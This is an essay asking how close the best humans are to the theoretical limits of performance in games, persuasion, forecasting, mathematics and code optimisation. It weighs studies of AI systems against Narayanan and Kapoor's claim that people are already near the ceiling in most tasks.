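Even in chess positions with only four pieces, a grandmaster can fall well short of perfect play. Researchers have computed tables of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early table to test Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. Browne had a king and queen against a king and rook, in a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, and the rules allowed him 50. He failed at his first attempt. After studying the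 ending, he tried again from another position and won on the 50th move.

Nobody knows how well chess can be played with all the pieces on the board. When the strongest engines play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so the organisers of engine championships use lopsided openings to get decisive results. This suggests that the engines are already hard to improve on, at least at avoiding losses. But they may share a weakness that none of them can exploit, as the leading Go programs did.

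### Go

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and nobody knows how to play perfectly on the full board. Long before computers could play well, professionals guessed how they would do against a perfect opponent. In Go the weaker player can place extra stones before the game begins, and a common guess was that a top professional would need three or four. Hideyuki Fujisawa, one of the best Japanese players of the last century, was more modest, saying that if there were a hundred things to know about Go, he knew perhaps six.

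DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. A later version won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in all three games of their match. Handicap games are a better measure of the size of the lead. In 2018 Ke Jie lost to the program FineArt despite a two-stone head start. In his 2019 retirement match against the program HanDol, Lee won one game and lost another with the same head start.

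The best programs are therefore roughly two stones stronger than the best humans, and probably more by now. The professionals' guess of three or four stones could still be right if today's programs play almost perfectly, but Fujisawa may have been closer to the truth.

The best human play in Go has also improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for over six decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, so the plateau before 2016 was not the limit of human ability. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than the old ones.

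| Game | Best human | Best machine | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Perfect | Perfect | A draw |
| Checkers | Tinsley, who lost two of 45 match games to Chinook | Never loses from the starting position | A draw |
| Chess | A rating of 2,882 | A rating of about 3,650, in a separate pool | Unknown, except with seven or fewer pieces |
| Go | About two stones or more below the best programs | Far above any professional | Unknown on the full board |

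### The claim that people are already near the ceiling

Chess and Go may be unusual. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They accept that people have important limitations, notably speed, which is why machines win so easily at chess. But they think speed doesn't matter in most areas, and that AI could far outperform people on only a few real tasks. Many other tasks, they say, have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and people are already close to that limit.

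Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% has an average error of 0.21, the lowest possible, and someone who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. If trained forecasters already average 0.22, a perfect forecaster could improve on them by only 0.01.

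Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

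In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. The list is useful, but we can't tell which limit applies to a task just by looking at it. Before 2016, nobody could have told from Go professionals' results alone that their play had room to improve.

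### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could beat unusually persuasive people at persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI model without knowing which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. From the change in ratings, the researchers subtracted the change that followed a neutral chat on another topic.

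The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The laypeople in the selected group were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a three-week persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professional fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

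| Persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while its leads over the other groups come from pooled results. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of about one point in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. This doesn't show that people can't learn persuasion from AI, because the debaters had only two four-hour sessions, while Go professionals improved after studying superhuman programs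 for years.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted very well how persuasive they were, and it didn't seem to matter much whether the claims were true.

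Persuasion in text chats is thus more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because the machine's advantage comes from speed. They could reply that simple tools would help the humans, which is plausible. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so a debater couldn't insert paragraphs she had prepared the day before. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may have slowed people down compared with real campaigns.

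Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also covered only actions against one's own interest, and moving a slider on a survey sacrifices nothing. The fourth experiment came a little closer to testing such actions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody has shown that AI is better than people at persuading someone to do something that would seriously harm them, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this ethically.

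So the prediction holds as stated, but the broader claim that trained people are near the limit in persuasion does not. The experiments provide little evidence about how much more persuasive than the AI anything could be. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Perhaps no honest persuader could have won over the other 52% in 15 minutes. Tripling the number of claims added about four points. Tripling it again might add four more, but few people could take in the resulting 110-plus claims in one conversation.

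The effects also faded over the next five to ten months. The AI's average effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Measured by lasting changes in belief, the AI's lead was only 1.5 points.

### Forecasting

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

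The institute itself mentions a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Warren Hatch of the forecasting firm Good Judgment complains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that today's AI models answer completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. In a head-to-head contest, everyone forecasts the same events.

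The forecasting site Metaculus holds such contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in its spring 2026 cup and an AI came third. On 5 September an AI won the next cup, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours. The article notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

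*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a better test of trained humans in teams. Ten professional forecasters played as a team against a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

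AI has therefore not meaningfully outperformed trained teams, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It does worse against humans on less familiar kinds of question. The experts Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

But we would see the bots match people whether they had reached a ceiling or were about to surpass human ability. The change from spring to summer was too small for us to tell which.

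### How much room forecasting has left

Good forecasters disagree, which is one sign that they are not at the limit. If one says 60% and another says 80% using the same public information, they can't both have the best possible forecast. Averaging them to get 70% gives a squared error 0.01 lower than the average of their two squared errors, whether or not the event happens. If it happens, for example, their errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the error of the combined forecast is 0.09. The professionals and the bots in Wilson's match had nearly equal totals but differed a great deal from question to question, so a score at least somewhat better than either was possible.

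To guess how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team between 40 and 50, and someone who knew every outcome 100. He has no way to calculate the limit, so he tries analogies. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets were only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film revenues. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as those markets improved on the models, it would score 56. If it led the best humans by as much as the best human team leads other superforecasters, it would score 65. If its lead matched a chess engine's lead over human players, it would score 85.

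These differences are smaller than they sound. Alexander imagines that a market puts the chance of an event at 50% and the event then happens. On average, the three hypothetical forecasters would have said 54%, 56% and 62%. He finds even this exciting, though he describes much of the arithmetic as back-of-the-napkin, and we can't infer from chess how predictable elections are. He is about 70% confident that AI will go well beyond the best people.

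Reeves takes the markets' small advantage over simple models as a sign that most of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander replies that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He calculates that professionals on Metaculus improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in the sports study. How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone calling a coin toss could predict the result much better with a camera that measured how fast the coin was spinning.

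Much of the information that would improve forecasts is public, but people don't have time to read it. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He says AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Teams of superforecasters might have done the same reading if someone had paid them to, so AI's advantage here is again speed, and people's forecasts are currently less accurate than they could be partly because their time is expensive.

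How far ahead people can forecast also depends on their skill. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Someone who measured only ordinary forecasters might have concluded that the future becomes unpredictable much sooner than it does. Physics limits weather forecasts to roughly 15 days, but nobody has worked out a similar limit for politics.

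### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this kind, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on luck. Open problems also ensure that the machine is compared with the best humans, since nobody has solved them. But people score zero on any list of unsolved problems, so a single success puts the machine ahead without showing whether people couldn't solve the problem or hadn't yet got round to it.

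Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a list of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a September 2026 run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them. Some of the more than one thousand problems Erdős posed have occupied many mathematicians for decades, while others have attracted little attention, so whether the two solutions are impressive depends on which kind of problem they solved. The 66 failures are also weak evidence about the limit, since AI might have solved more with a larger budget.

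In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, as Genewein and colleagues note. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. For instance, "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true and easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. People still have to read the definitions and decide whether a result matters.

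Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Neither that proof nor a large number of manuscripts shows that people had reached their limit. A few hundred extra mathematicians might have produced many of the same papers. Soon after AI models found faster methods for 3-SAT, O'Donnell and Kintali published simpler proofs, so people could clearly follow and improve the ideas.

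The result hardest to attribute to neglect concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of the world's best mathematicians had tried to prove it and failed. At Thanksgiving 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. If the proof stands, it is good evidence that AI can find things that people would not have found for a long time, although a person helped produce this proof. It doesn't show that people would never have found one without AI.

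The proof's length affects whether people can use it. According to Mowshowitz, the original was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, one reader would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the long version and five or six weeks to read the short one. The long proof was impractical for a person to read because of its length, rather than the difficulty of any single step.

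Some theorems have no known short proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a computer to study whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and someone reading 50 characters a second without a break would need more than 120,000 years to read it. No known method would let an unaided human solve this problem, but people wrote the program that solved it.

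### Making code run faster

Engineering problems often have a natural scale, but the numbers may not directly measure how far the best humans fall short of what is possible. One of Anthropic's own tests is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that its AI made the code about 52 times as fast, and estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

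Anthropic's comparison measures how long a person needs to reach 4, not the most she could reach with a month, so these two figures don't show that the machine is 13 times better than a person can be. Three fourfold improvements in a row would give a factor of 64, so if each took as long as the first, a person would pass 52 in 12 to 24 hours. Later improvements are usually harder to find, so it would probably take longer, and a person might get stuck.

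The speedup factor also depends on how slow the original code was, so a comparison with the hardware's limit would be more informative. Suppose the original program takes ten hours, and the calculations it has to do would take ten minutes on the same processor running at full speed. Then no program that does those calculations can be more than 60 times as fast, and one that is 52 times as fast is close to the limit. Somebody might still beat 60 by finding a way to train the model with fewer calculations, but that would be a mathematical discovery, and nobody can say in advance how many of those remain.

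Genewein and colleagues mention two other feats of engineering: translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Translating a large program is more tedious than difficult, and a team of programmers could do it with enough time. That makes little practical difference to a company that needs the program this month, but it makes the translation weak evidence about the limits of what people could ever do.

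### What makes the gap small or large

How far the best players fall short in each game depends mostly on how deep a search the game requires. In noughts and crosses, a few rules make search unnecessary. In chess and Go, a move's value can depend on an exact sequence many moves long, where one mistake ruins the result, so being roughly right can't make up for shallow calculation. The same is true of long proofs and code optimisation. People do better when good judgement about the next step is nearly as useful as looking twenty steps ahead, which may be why Tinsley, who knew an enormous number of checkers positions, could play almost perfectly.

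Noise lowers the best possible score and also hides any remaining gap between that score and a forecaster's own. Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%, and a perfect forecaster who always says 70% competes with one who always says 60%. Over fifty such events, about the number of questions in the Metaculus Cup, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 22% of the time. It would take around 340 events for the better forecaster's expected lead to be twice as large as its typical random variation. A tie in a noisy contest is therefore consistent with a real difference in skill, and a single win is only weak evidence of one.

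Solvers who all lack the same information perform more alike, and all fall far short of what they could do with it. A doctor and a machine that see the same blurred scan may be equally accurate, and both would do better with a sharper one. One can do better than the other by gathering more information, as the forecasting bots do when they read foreign election results. People can also phone a witness or visit a factory, though a machine can ask a person to do it.

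A faster mind gains less where progress requires experiments, unless it can replace them with calculations. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games, could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days because the rules of Go fully determine what follows from each move. Forecasting allows a partial substitute. According to Hindustan Times, companies show a bot only the news up to some past date and let it forecast events that have since happened, as many times as they like. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they remember. New drugs offer no such shortcut, and until someone runs the trial, the best doctor and the best machine may both choose a treatment far from the best one without detecting the error.
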